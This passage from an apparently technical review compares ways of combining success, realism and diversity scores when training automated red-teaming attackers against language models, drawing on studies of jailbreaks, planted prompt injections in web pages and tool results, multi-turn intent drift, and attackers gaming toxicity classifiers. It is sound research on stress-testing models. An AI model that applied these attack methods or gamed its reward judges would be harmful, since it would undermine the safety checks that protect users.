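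An appendix describes the diversity term, which had the same weight as success and used a reference set written by the untrained model. The small loss on familiar goals and the gain on unseen ones came from a run in which Qwen3-8B was also the target. The successful attacks in that run were even more varied than those of the untrained model. The appendix charts these results goal by goal but gives no overall rates.

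The other run used Gemma-3-12b-it as the target and trained for three epochs (passes through the training data) instead of one. These settings had worked best without the diversity term, but training collapsed when the term was added, and success on familiar goals became extremely low. The researchers could not explain the collapse but thought further tuning might prevent it. The target and the length of training both changed, and each result comes from a single run, so we can't tell which change mattered.

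The size of the success reward may be part of the problem. The appendix gives it as 0.2 for both runs, although the main text says that 1.0 worked best. If 0.2 is correct, success added only as much to an attack's score as a 0.2 drop in its average similarity to the reference set, so "equal weights" would have made novelty very important.

### Why fixed weights are hard to set

A weight's effect depends on how much its score varies. Ichihara and colleagues prove this for GRPO, the training method that compares attacks within a group. When the scores are unrelated and the group is large, each score's correlation with the final training signal equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. If two equally weighted scores have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so the attacker would learn almost entirely from the second score.

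The spread of the success score also changes during training. Suppose a group of 16 attacks has realism scores with a standard deviation of 0.02. If four attacks succeed, an attack that is 0.02 more realistic than average gains about 0.05 in training weight from its realism. If none succeed, all the variation in the total comes from realism, and the same 0.02 adds 1.0. Realism then counts more than 20 times as much, even though the formula and the weights have not changed.

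Groups with no successes are common early in training. In Tava's runs with a success-only reward, the typical success rate over the first three updates was 4%, and only 39% of groups contained both successes and failures. By the last three updates, the success rate had risen to 40% and the share of mixed groups to 89%. If the reward had included a realism or novelty term, most groups at the start would have trained the attacker on that term alone.

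The target's robustness matters too. Zhao and colleagues reran the curiosity-driven method several times, changing only the weight on success. Variety of wording runs from 0 to 1 in the table, and higher is better.

| Weight on success | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, with no novelty terms | 88.5% | 0.04 |
| 1.0 | 86.8% | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 |

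Cutting the weight from 1.0 to 0.4 lowered the success rate by 18 percentage points, and cutting it further to 0.3 lowered it by another 25. At a weight of 0.4, changing only how the reward measured novelty of meaning lowered the success rate from 69% to 48%. When Zhao and colleagues switched to more robust Llama models and kept the weight at 1.0, success dropped sharply, as the break-even calculation would predict, since genuine attacks become less worthwhile as the target gets harder to break.

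Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the novelty weights need tuning and that the right values may depend on the model or task. Even so, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI kept the original entropy and novelty weights when they used the curiosity-driven method as a baseline in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*.

Changing a weight sometimes has almost no effect. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems correctly and keep its answers short. Keeping answers short was much easier. In a similar run with a smaller model, the length score was nearly perfect within about 100 of 500 training steps, while correctness temporarily fell. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers to competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only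 a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. Fluency could similarly be the easier objective in an attacker's reward, since Hong and colleagues found their gibberish term easy to satisfy, whereas success against a robust target is hard.

### Standardising each score before adding

One remedy is to apply GRPO's rescaling, which uses the group's average and standard deviation, to each score separately before adding them. Ichihara and colleagues show that two unrelated scores then each correlate at 0.71 with the training signal, whatever their original spread. Multiplying a score by a positive constant or adding a constant to it no longer changes the training signal.

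This fixed the translation model that had stopped writing Japanese. A separate language model picked the new translations over those from before training 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the plain sum. Both scores used in training rose only slightly, accuracy by 0.01 and readability by 0.02.

The order of adding and standardising the scores matters. Suppose a group contains two attacks, each scoring 0 or 1 for success and for novelty, and one attack scores 0 on both. Adding first gives the other attack a training weight of +0.71 whether it is both successful and novel or only successful. Standardising first gives it +1.41 for achieving both and +0.71 for achieving only one. *BalCapRL* (2026), which applies the method to image captioning, proves more generally that adding first discards information about how each total was made up.

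Liu and colleagues found that standardising the scores before adding them gave better results than adding them first in tests on tool use, mathematics and programming. When they standardised first, a small model wrote fewer overlong answers on one set of competition problems, and its accuracy was 29.4%, compared with 23.1% when they added first.

Standardising the scores before adding them can still leave the attacker with nothing to learn from. Suppose two of three attacks succeed but aren't novel, and the third is novel but fails. The standardised success and novelty scores are then exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally. Liu and colleagues nevertheless give this pattern of scores as one where their method produces a useful signal.

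Standardising also does not remove compensation. Dividing a score by its standard deviation is the same as changing its weight, so within any one group the result is still a weighted sum. Among the six failures in the running example, the near-gibberish breach (A) still ranks first with a standardised total of 0.20, followed by E with 0.16 and the plausible request (C) with 0.04. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly criticises the method as a form of "implicit reward weighting" in which conflicting rewards still interfere with each other.

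Standardising does change the balance between success and novelty as training proceeds. When one attack in 16 succeeds, its standardised success score is +3.9, which will outweigh most differences in novelty. When 15 succeed, each gets only +0.26, so novelty has more influence over which successes the attacker learns from. This shift is sensible, but when none succeed, every standardised success score is zero and novelty still counts in full, so the attacker can learn to write varied prompts that don't work.

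Another remedy is to cap the bonus at a fraction of the main reward, so that a failed attack with a main reward of zero would get no bonus for being novel. *CDE* (2025) uses such a cap to train language models more generally, and warns that simply adding a curiosity bonus "can be unstable and suboptimal".

### When a sum is good enough

That cap also removes one of the main advantages of adding, which is that a sum can distinguish between attacks even when they all fail. With equal weights, raising realism by 0.1 raises the sum by 0.05, even if success is zero. It raises the product by 0.1 times the success score, which is zero for a failed attack. Early in training, when most groups contain no successes, a sum gives the attacker some signal to learn from.

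Whether that direction is useful depends on the secondary criterion. Bullwinkel and colleagues score the quality of the attack prompt separately from its success. They describe a failed attack in which the untrained attacker added commentary that gave away its intention. That attack would score low on both, while a failed attack without the commentary could score higher on prompt quality and would be closer to one that works. Rewarding novelty doesn't necessarily bring the attacker closer to success, although it may help the attacker find an effective attack by chance.

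Sums are also simple to optimise and monitor. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so a tester can plot each term during training and see how much it contributes to the total reward. The average of a product generally can't be worked out from the averages of its factors. If half the attacks score 1 for success and 0 for realism, and the other half score the reverse, both averages are 0.5 but the average product is 0.

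Where the criteria barely conflict, a rough choice of weights may be enough. In Zhao and colleagues' results, adding the novelty terms at the default weights raised variety of wording from 0.04 to 0.57 and lowered the success rate by less than two percentage points. Beyond that, each further unit of variety reduced success by a larger amount, so the four results form an outward-bulging curve when plotted, which is the shape that suits a weighted sum.

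However, this is weak evidence about the front's shape. The points that a weighted-sum search finds tend to lie on an outward bulge even if the front sags between them, because the search skips everything in the sag. Zhao and colleagues' own method, which puts a threshold on success and also measures novelty differently, found more varied attacks at similar success rates, so these sums had evidently missed some variety.

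## What does multiplying the scores find and miss?

Multiplying the scores mostly prevents a high score on one objective from making up for a low score on another, as it can in a sum. In the running example, the product therefore ranks the plausible request (C) first and the two extreme failures (A and E) last.

### The product as a soft "and"

Suppose each score is the probability that an attack is good enough in one respect. If the judgements are independent, the product is the probability that the attack is good enough in every respect. The product works like a logical "and", except that it gives a probability instead of a yes or no.

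In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) used this idea to make a chatbot both helpful and harmless. Their reward models rated replies on a log-odds scale. Such ratings were usually added, but the researchers converted each one into the probability that the reply beats a reference reply, then added the logarithms of those probabilities. This ranks replies in the same order as multiplying the probabilities.

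In their example, one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each quality, and another has a 45% chance on one and 99% on the other. The two replies tie when the log-odds are added. Multiplying the probabilities puts the balanced reply ahead, 0.81 to 0.45, but so does adding them, 1.80 to 1.44. The tie is therefore partly due to the log-odds scale, on which going from 90% to 99% counts as much as going from 45% to 90%.

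Wang and colleagues then sampled up to 191 replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score. The replies chosen this way beat the original model's median on both qualities more often than those chosen by the best of several weighted sums. They also tended to score similarly on the two qualities, whereas the weighted sum often chose replies much better on one than the other.

The independence assumption applies to the judgements of a given reply, so helpfulness and harmlessness can still be related across replies. The assumption can matter a lot for middling scores. If C has a 52% chance of being severe enough and a 52% chance of being realistic enough, the chance that it is both could be anywhere from 4% to 52%, and the product's 27% is right only under independence. For A, with 98% and 10%, the range is 8% to 10%, so C's lead over A depends partly on the assumption. If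 the success score measures how bad a failure is rather than how likely it is to count as one, the product isn't a probability and needs another justification.

### Why all-rounders win

The bias towards balanced attacks follows from a simple identity:

s × r = (average of s and r)² − (half the gap between them)²

This is 0.54² − 0.44² = 0.098 for A and 0.52² − 0² = 0.270 for C. A's higher average adds only about 0.02, while the gap between its scores subtracts 0.19.

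A search that multiplies success by realism over-samples attacks that score moderately well on both. It under-samples severe failures with odd triggers, which matter to a developer facing deliberate attackers, because those attackers don't care whether a prompt looks natural. It also under-samples mild failures in ordinary use, which may account for most of the complaints a company receives.

The second omission happens because a realism score doesn't measure frequency. Expected harm is also a product, but it is the harm a failure does multiplied by how often it happens. E's realism score is less than twice C's (0.98 against 0.52), whereas people might make E's everyday request a thousand times as often as C's unusual one. If the success score measures harm, E would then do about 190 times as much total harm as C, yet its product is only about a third of C's.

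### OpenAI's four-factor reward

In December 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI described an attacker trained on a product of four scores, in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*. The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attacker was a model the size of GPT-3.5 without safety training. For the jailbreak tests, which tried to draw unsafe replies, a language model turned requests written by human red-teamers into specific goals. Each goal came with an example attack and a question for judging whether the reply had met it. The attacker made a series of attempts at each goal and could see its earlier ones. Its reward was:

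success × similarity to the example × style diversity × length

- **Similarity to the example** kept attacks close to the example for their goal. The examples were varied, so this discouraged the attacker from using one attack for everything.
- **Style diversity** rewarded an attack for differing from the most similar earlier attempt, after removing the part of the text representation that reflected the goal.
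- **Length** favoured short attacks, because the attacker could otherwise seem diverse by adding arbitrary text.

The score for similarity to the example counted only on the first attempt, and the score for style diversity only on later ones, so each attack's overall score was the product of at most three factors. Beutel and colleagues report that multiplying the scores was the most effective way to make the attacker pursue all the aims at once and "not give up on any one".

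The style factor could remove most of an attack's reward. It compared each attack with the batch average and passed the result through a steep S-shaped curve. If the raw diversity scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, an attack one standard deviation below average kept about 8% of its reward, and an attack equally far above average kept about 92%.

The table shows the jailbreak results. Diversity is the average distance between text representations, and the ± figures show variation over three training runs.

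| Method | Success | Diversity | Style diversity | Success on the stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker before training | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.67 | Not given |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.96 ± 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Curiosity baseline (a sum) | 0.69 ± 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Product, one attempt per goal in training | 0.89 ± 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Product, five attempts | 0.86 ± 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
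| Full method (five attempts, diversity of style only) | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.03 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than plain reinforcement learning's, but its attacks were seven times as diverse. The curiosity baseline's results varied so much between runs that its average success rate is not very informative.

The "success" column counts replies that OpenAI's Moderation API, a general classifier for unsafe content, scored above 0.5. The last column counts replies that fulfilled the goal, and by that measure the full method succeeded only 3% of the time.

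The attacker mostly ignored the goal because the success factor in the product was itself an average of two judges' scores. One score came from the Moderation API and the other from a question specific to the goal, so an attack that drew unsafe content unrelated to the goal could still earn 0.5. If an attack aimed at both judges satisfies either both or neither, it must work more than half as often as one aimed at the Moderation API alone to be worth trying. Beutel and colleagues attribute the attacker's behavior to the difficulty of satisfying both judges.

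*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general version of the same problem, in which fixed weights steer training towards whichever rewards are easiest or give the most frequent feedback. A footnote in the OpenAI paper mentions multiplying the two judges' scores as another option. An attack that ignored its goal would then have received almost no reward, but most other attacks would have received almost none either, because attacks so rarely met their goals.

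The Moderation API was also a poor guide to whether a reply would help an attacker. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On replies that people scored above zero, the API's verdict was off by an average of 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. That paper used the API's yes-or-no flag, while Beutel and colleagues used its highest category score, so the two studies are only roughly comparable.

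A second experiment avoided the problem by using only one success judge, with a question specific to each goal. The attacker planted instructions in web pages or tool results to make the target do something its user hadn't asked for, such as answering an unrelated question. Attackers trained with the three versions of the product reward succeeded 32–42% of the time, compared with 2% before training, and diversity fell only from 0.23 to about 0.20. Because the task was different, the higher success rate can't be credited entirely to the single judge, but the result shows that an attacker can learn to follow specific goals when trained on a product of scores.

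### Is multiplying better than adding?

The OpenAI paper doesn't show what multiplying the scores finds or misses, because it doesn't compare a product with a sum in a controlled test. The curiosity baseline adds its scores, but it also lacks the specific goals and the example attacks, and it measures novelty differently. In a separate comparison with one run per setting, the similarity factor increased diversity considerably and the goal judge did not. Much of the gain may therefore come from what the reward measured rather than how it combined the measurements.

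The closest controlled test comes from ordinary chatbot training. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to give good answers that differed from one another. In one version they multiplied the quality and diversity scores, and in another they standardised both scores and then added them.

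| Reward | Win rate on general questions | Win rate on creative writing | Distinct answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.2% | 69.2% | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Including diversity made a large difference, but it mattered little whether the scores were added or multiplied. Li and colleagues chose the product mainly for convenience, because it needs no weights and isn't affected by differences in scale.

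*Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of smart-home assistants, found a clearer advantage for multiplying. With the multiplicative reward, any one failure could cancel out the other scores. Replacing it with a sum lowered overall accuracy by 4.62%.

Neither experiment involved attacks or sorted its results into types, so for now only the mathematics supports the claim that multiplying the scores under-samples extreme failures.

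Multiplying scores also doesn't stop a model from raising one of them superficially. When Li and colleagues rewarded correct mathematics answers for containing unusual word sequences, the model often added text in another language or remarks about how hard the problem was. Its average accuracy was 22.5%, slightly below the 23.4% it reached when trained for correctness alone. A diversity measure based on meaning raised accuracy to 26.9%.

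### Products inside judges

Many recent systems use a product inside the judge, before the search compares success with anything else. An early example is StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues built. They were responding to jailbreak papers that counted any reply without an explicit refusal as a success. One had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 by translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the replies were generally vacuous or incoherent. Their formula is:

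(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1, so a refusal scores zero whatever else the reply contains. Specificity and persuasiveness are rated from 1 to 5, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Without the rescaling, a useless reply that didn't refuse would score above zero. The two ratings can still compensate for each other, so a very specific but wholly unconvincing reply gets 0.5.

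StrongREJECT's scores differed from the human ratings by 0.08 on average, while those from a simple search for refusal phrases differed by 0.58. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the formula, because the judges also used different instructions and models. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) still uses the formula, counting any score above zero as a failure. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that StrongREJECT performed consistently well on two different sets of replies.

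Attackers that hold long conversations also face what *SEMA* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls intent drift. The conversation drifts to a harmless topic, so the target answers willingly. *SEMA*'s reward multiplies the reply's alignment with the original goal by the average of the reply's risk and level of detail.

Removing the alignment factor lowered the average success rate against three targets from 67.5% to 50.4%, even though the targets refused less often. When the only reward was for avoiding refusals, the attacker learned to ask harmless questions, so the targets never refused and no attack succeeded. These tests show that alignment needs to be in the reward, but they don't compare multiplying by it with adding it.

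Bullwinkel and colleagues adapted this reward for their attackers, with GPT-4.1 rating each quality from 0 to 10:

- Attack reward: intent alignment × (harm + detail) / 200
- Prompt reward: faithfulness to the goal × (use of the assigned strategy + coherence) / 200

Suppose a reply is lurid and detailed but mostly off target, with ratings of 2 for alignment and 9 for both harm and detail. Its attack reward is 0.18. A reply that is on target but only mildly harmful, with ratings of 9, 3 and 3 in the same order, gets 0.27. Averaging the three ratings would reverse the ranking, with 0.67 for the first reply and 0.50 for the second. Similarly, a prompt with a faithfulness rating of 1 can't get more than 0.10 however well written it is, so drifting to an easier goal brings little reward.

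Because the formula adds the scores in brackets, a harmless reply can still get half the maximum score. For example, a reply rated 10 for alignment, 0 for harm and 10 for detail would score 0.5.

Bullwinkel and colleagues add the two standardised rewards, with a weight of 1 on the attack and 0.5 on the prompt, so a well-written attack that fails can still get some reward. Neither reward includes diversity, and the attacker almost always ended up presenting its requests as research for a thriller or crime novel. Multiplying the rewards would not protect diversity either, unless diversity were one of them.

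### What happens near zero

When scores are multiplied, an attack that fails completely gets zero reward. This discourages varied prompts that don't work, but it also stops the attacker from learning which failed attacks were better. If each attack has a 4% chance of succeeding and success is scored 0 or 1, a group of 16 has about a 52% chance of containing no successes. Every product in such a group is zero, so GRPO gives every attack a training weight of zero, however much they differ in realism.

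In an extreme case, Feng and colleagues used a small Llama model as the attacker, and it kept refusing to write attacks and never learned any. They solved this by first fine-tuning it on its own well-formed attempts. A factor can also start near zero and recover. Bullwinkel and colleagues multiplied the reward for an attacker's private reasoning by its commitment to the task. This reward was close to zero at first because the model kept objecting, but it rose after about ten training steps, presumably because a few attempts scored slightly better than the rest.

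Scores that are merely close to zero cause a different problem. If every product in a group is around 0.02, GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies tiny differences between them, many of which may be noise from the judge. Li and colleagues found that omitting this division helped when rewards were noisy and close together. With their product reward, omitting it raised the number of distinct answers from 3.35 to 5.49 and improved quality.

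A product is also more vulnerable to a single wrong score than an average is. Suppose one attack deserves 0.8 on each of four criteria and another deserves 0.6 on each, so their products are 0.41 and 0.13. If a judge mistakenly gives the first attack 0.1 on one criterion, its product falls to 0.05 and it ranks below the second. Its average falls only to 0.63, which still ranks it first. Scores that are too high matter most when the true score is low. If a judge rated A's realism as 0.30 instead of 0.10, A's product would triple to 0.294, enough to beat C.

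Consistent errors are worse because they can remove whole types of failure from the results. For example, a realism judge that underrates conversations about harmful requests lowers the product for all of them.

Each added factor is another chance for a good attack to end up with a product near zero. If each judge independently gives a good attack a score near zero 5% of the time, this happens to about 10% of good attacks with two judges and about 26% with six. Adding factors doesn't always favour attacks with even scores. With two factors, an attack that scores 0.7 on both beats one that scores 1 and 0.3, by 0.49 to 0.30. But with four, an attack that scores 0.7 on all of them loses to one that scores 1 on three and 0.3 on the fourth, by 0.24 to 0.30.

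### What a floor does

A common remedy is to rescale a factor so that it never gets close to zero. Beutel and colleagues rescaled the length factor to run from 0.5 to 1, because they had found that rewards near zero hurt training and they considered length less important than the other aims. An attack could then lose at most half its reward for being too long.

A floor also brings back some of the compensation that multiplying removed. With a floor of f, realism becomes f + (1 − f) × r, and the product becomes:

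f × s + (1 − f) × s × r

This is a weighted sum of the success score alone and the original product, so as the floor rises, realism affects the result less and less, until it has no effect. The next table shows the running example with three different floors.

| Failure | No floor | Floor of 0.1 | Floor of 0.27 | Floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.098 | 0.186 | 0.336 | **0.539** |
| B | 0.210 | 0.259 | **0.342** | 0.455 |
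| C | **0.270** | **0.295** | 0.338 | 0.395 |
| D | 0.216 | 0.224 | 0.239 | 0.258 |
| E | 0.098 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| F | 0.225 | 0.253 | 0.299 | 0.363 |

A floor of 0.5 has the same effect as the lenient judge that moved every realism score halfway to 1, and ranks the near-gibberish breach (A) first. C wins only while the floor is below about 0.25, B wins between about 0.25 and 0.29, and A wins above that. A tester who adds a floor just to keep training stable could end up with the severe but implausible failures that multiplying the scores was meant to screen out.

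Putting the floor on success instead rewards failed attacks for realism, so the attacker can still learn when nothing works. But it shifts the bias toward realism. With success rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1, the everyday request with a slight fault (E) scores highest, at 0.539, and a perfectly realistic attack that achieves nothing earns 0.5, more than C's 0.395.

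## What changes when a score only has to pass a threshold?

Under a sum or a product, more success keeps improving an attack's score, even after the target has clearly failed. Under a threshold rule, success beyond a set level doesn't improve the score, so the search can focus on improving the other criterion. In the running example, requiring a success score of 0.5 makes the plausible request (C) the winner, although the near-gibberish breach (A) scores almost twice as high on success.

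A tester who uses this rule has to choose which score gets the threshold. A less obvious choice is whether every attack has to pass or only the average score across many attacks.

### Enough success, then as much novelty as possible

Zhao and colleagues built DiveR-CT around a success threshold. They argue that a tester has little reason to prefer a reply that a classifier rates 96% likely to be toxic over one it rates 83% likely. The classifier is imperfect, so a person might find the lower-scoring reply worse. Rewarding the difference also narrows the search to whatever gets the highest scores.

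Zhao and colleagues' attacker maximises novelty while keeping the average toxicity score of the target's replies at or above a required level, such as 0.7. It must also keep its prompts fluent. The novelty terms and their weights come from the curiosity-driven attacker of Hong and colleagues, but Zhao and colleagues changed how one of the terms measures novelty.

Reinforcement learning needs a single reward, so the training method turns each requirement into a penalty with an adjustable weight, known as a Lagrange multiplier. Ignoring the fluency requirement, the attacker maximises:

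novelty + λ × (average success − required success)

Here λ is the multiplier. After each batch, training compares the batch's average success with the requirement and updates the multiplier:

new λ = λ × exp(0.2 × λ × shortfall)

Suppose the requirement is 0.7 and a batch averages 0.5, a shortfall of 0.2. A multiplier of 1 then grows by 4%, and a multiplier of 5 grows by 22%. If the batch exceeds the requirement, the shortfall is negative and the multiplier shrinks. (The real update also has some momentum and a cap.)

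At any moment the attacker is maximising a weighted sum, but the weights change over time. Both multipliers start at 1, which gives success a third of the total weight. If the success multiplier rose to 8 while the fluency multiplier stayed at 1, success would have 80% of the total weight.

The weight on success can therefore adapt to how hard the target is to break, unlike a fixed weight. Against the more robust Llama chat models, where the sum's success rate had dropped sharply, DiveR-CT with a requirement of 0.6 succeeded more often and produced more varied attacks.

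### The comparison with a weighted sum

The main experiments, from 2024, targeted a small GPT-2 model trained to follow instructions. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues adjusted how heavily the sum weighted success until the sum's success rate roughly matched that of each threshold.

| Method | Attack success rate | Variety of wording | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, weight of 1.0 on success | 86.8% | 0.57 | 0.076 |
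| Threshold of 0.9 | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.110 |
| Sum, weight of 0.4 | 69.2% | 0.80 | 0.084 |
| Threshold of 0.7 | 68.6% | 0.83 | 0.123 |
| Sum, weight of 0.3 | 44.4% | 0.83 | 0.083 |
| Threshold of 0.5 | 48.5% | 0.84 | 0.128 |

The last column is the semantic Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different attacks in a sample. The published values appear to be fractions of a sample of 1,000. If so, a score of 0.110 means about 110 different attacks and 0.076 means about 76. Both diversity columns cover only successful attacks, so prompts that are novel but harmless don't inflate them.

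Lowering the sum's weight on success barely increased variety of meaning. The Vendi score rose only from 0.076 to 0.083, while the success rate fell from 87% to 44%. The strictest threshold produced a Vendi score above 0.083 with a success rate of 87%.

The extra variety included a new kind of failure. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the toxicity classifier with Llama Guard 2, which covers more kinds of harm. DiveR-CT's attacker then found prompts about breaking into databases and obtaining passwords. The curiosity-driven attacker, given the same classifier, wrote offensive questions about groups of people, much as before. But not all of the new successes were serious. In one, the target made up a password, "1234567890", and the classifier scored the reply at 99%.

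DiveR-CT's prompts were also more useful for making the target model safer. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a separate version of the GPT-2 model to refuse each method's successful prompts. The version trained on DiveR-CT's prompts was the most resistant to other red-teaming test sets.

### How much of the gain comes from the threshold?

The comparison in the table changes two things at once. The sum measures novelty of meaning against all earlier attacks, whereas DiveR-CT uses only the 16 most similar ones. The paper's ablations (versions of the method with one part changed) test each change separately, and the table below gives their Vendi scores.

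| Success rate | Sum | One change only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 69% | 0.084 | 0.117 (threshold) | 0.123 |
| 44–49% | 0.083 | 0.102 (novelty measure) | 0.128 |

The threshold seems to account for more than half of the gain in variety of meaning. In the first row, the threshold alone provides 0.033 of the 0.039 gain, or about 85%. In the second row, the novelty measure is added first and the threshold adds the remaining 0.026, or about 58%. Each figure averages three runs, with standard errors of up to about 0.017, so the exact split is uncertain. The threshold may do less for variety of wording. On the measure in the earlier table, the threshold alone scored 0.79 and the sum scored 0.80, though the threshold did better on a second measure of wording.

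The threshold probably helps because the multiplier, which sets the weight on success, keeps changing during training. In DiveR-CT's training runs, it rose sharply to its cap early on and then swung up and down, lagging slightly behind the success score. If the multiplier settled, a sum with the same fixed weight should lead to much the same attacker.

Zhao and colleagues believe these swings help. When the attacker exceeds the requirement, the multiplier falls and the attacker searches for novelty. When the multiplier later pulls it back towards success, it is more likely to try a new topic. The second row of the table comes closest to testing this idea. At nearly the same success rate and with the same novelty measure, the fixed weight reached 0.102 and the moving one 0.128. The two versions also treat fluency differently, but another ablation suggests this matters very little.

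### Does a threshold reduce gaming of the judge?

When an attacker gets no reward for raising a toxicity score from 0.90 to 0.99, training pushes it less toward learning the classifier's quirks. To check this, Zhao and colleagues rescored the attacks with a classifier that the attackers had never trained against. Success rates fell most for the attacker trained for success alone. At each of the three success levels, DiveR-CT kept a higher success rate under the new classifier than the method that sums the objectives. Both methods' success rates fell less at moderate success levels than at high ones.

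The size of the effect is hard to trust because the paper describes its classifier as a detector for Danish hate speech in the main text but as an English one in the appendix.

A threshold can also make the attacker more likely to game the classifier. If a target rarely fails, the multiplier keeps rising until the attacker finds something the classifier accepts, whether or not it is a real failure. Some of DiveR-CT's published successes against Llama 3 seem to be false positives of this kind. In one, the target began a harmless joke about a customer at McDonald's, and the classifier rated the reply 94% likely to be toxic. The sum produced similar mistakes, so the threshold didn't cause them all.

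### Passing on average or passing every time

A required average of 0.5 allows more than half of the attacks to fail, because a few very successful attacks can make up for many failures. With that requirement, DiveR-CT's attacker failed 51.5% of the time.

In the running example, suppose a search maximizes realism while requiring a success score of at least 0.5. It could apply that threshold to every attack, as a gate, or only to the average score across attacks.

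| | Gate on every attack | Threshold on the average |
|---|---|---|
| What the search produces | C every time | A 45% of the time, E 55% |
| Average success | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Average realism | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Share of attacks that pass 0.5 | 100% | 45% |

The mixture meets the requirement and is more realistic on average than C, so a search with an average threshold will select it over C. But over half of its attacks are the everyday request with a slight fault (E), which scores only 0.10 for success. The same mixture problem stops a weighted sum from finding C.

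As under the weighted sum, A wins when the multiplier λ is above 1 and E wins when it is below 1, so an attacker trying to meet the required average would alternate between them and never settle on C. Raising the required average changes only how often each appears. At 0.9, the search would produce A about 91% of the time and E the rest. A gate at 0.6, by contrast, would select the contrived role-play (B).

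Zhao and colleagues chose an average because a red-teaming attacker doesn't have to meet its requirement every time. The tester wants a collection of attacks and can discard the failed ones afterwards. That is reasonable when the second criterion is novelty and the successful attacks are varied. It works badly in the running example, where discarding everything below 0.5 leaves only A. The average realism of what remains is 0.10, and C is still missing.

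Even with a novelty objective, a threshold on the average score lets successful attacks make up for failed ones. An attacker could repeat one reliable attack for half of each batch and fill the other half with novel prompts that do nothing.

### Paying for diversity only above a gate

*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate instead. Its attacker, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, writes multi-turn conversations. The success score, taken from SEMA, is alignment with the goal multiplied by the average of risk and detail. Every attack gets a reward for success, but only attacks that score above 0.45 and have the right format can also get a reward for diversity. The diversity reward depends on how an attack's strategy and content differ from those of other attacks.

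Early in training, the gate keeps the attacker from learning only to make its attacks different when a whole group of them fails. If fewer than two of the 28 attacks in a group pass the gate, none of them gets a diversity reward. The attacker can still learn from the success score below the gate, instead of getting the flat zero that a product would give it.

Song and colleagues trained versions with different gates and tested each on 30 harmful goals, with five attempts per goal. ASR@1 is the success rate of single attempts, and ASR@5 is the share of goals reached in at least one of the five attempts.

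| Gate | ASR@1 | ASR@5 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% | 86.7% | 0.321 |
| 0.3 | 62.7% | 93.3% | 0.270 |
| 0.45 | 66.7% | 93.3% | 0.259 |
| 0.6 | 56.7% | 86.7% | 0.268 |

Removing the gate raised diversity by about a quarter and cut the number of successful attempts from 100 to 62 out of 150. That is a large difference, even for a small test with apparently one training run per setting. The differences between the three gates are much less certain. Song and colleagues don't explain why success fell at 0.6, but too few attacks may have passed for the diversity reward to encourage much exploration.

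The attacker without a gate still reached 26 of the 30 goals within five attempts, compared with 28 for the gate at 0.45. It mostly wasted more attempts. The diversity figures also include failed attempts, so the 0.321 partly reflects variety that is no use to a tester.

#### What the gate leaves unprotected

Above the gate, CoFiBreak uses an ordinary weighted sum, so a high score on one objective can make up for a low score on another. Suppose two passing attacks score 0.9 and 0.5 for success, and success scores in the group have a standard deviation of 0.25. The first attack's lead is then worth 1.6 in training weight. Suppose also that the second attack is one standard deviation more varied on each of the method's three diversity terms. At the default diversity weight of 0.7, that extra variety is worth 1.12, so the more successful attack still gets more training weight. At a diversity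 weight of 1.5, it is worth 2.4, so the more varied attack gets more.

The published sweep is consistent with this. Within five attempts, the attacker reached all 30 goals with a diversity weight of 0.25, 28 with a weight of 0.7, and 22 with a weight of 1.5. In another test, the strategy weight stayed at 1.0, and ASR@1 fell from 53.3% to 36.0% when one of the two content weights rose from 0.3 to 0.4. Testers who use a gate therefore still have to choose weights carefully.

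Passing the gate can even lower an attack's total reward. The diversity rewards compare passing attacks with one another, so an attack that is less varied than the others gets a negative diversity reward. For example, if a repetitive attack is one standard deviation below average on all three terms, raising its success score from 0.44 to 0.46 would add about 0.08 for success and subtract 1.12 for lack of diversity. This discourages repetition, as intended, but it also means that a near miss can get a better training signal than a repetitive success.

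Which replies pass the gate depends on how the judge computes its score. With this judge, a gate at 0.45 screens out severe failures that drift from the goal and lets in some harmless replies that stay on it. For example, a fully risky and detailed reply with an alignment score of 0.4 scores 0.4 overall and fails, while a detailed reply that stays on the goal but contains nothing risky scores 0.5 and passes.

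#### What CoFiBreak found

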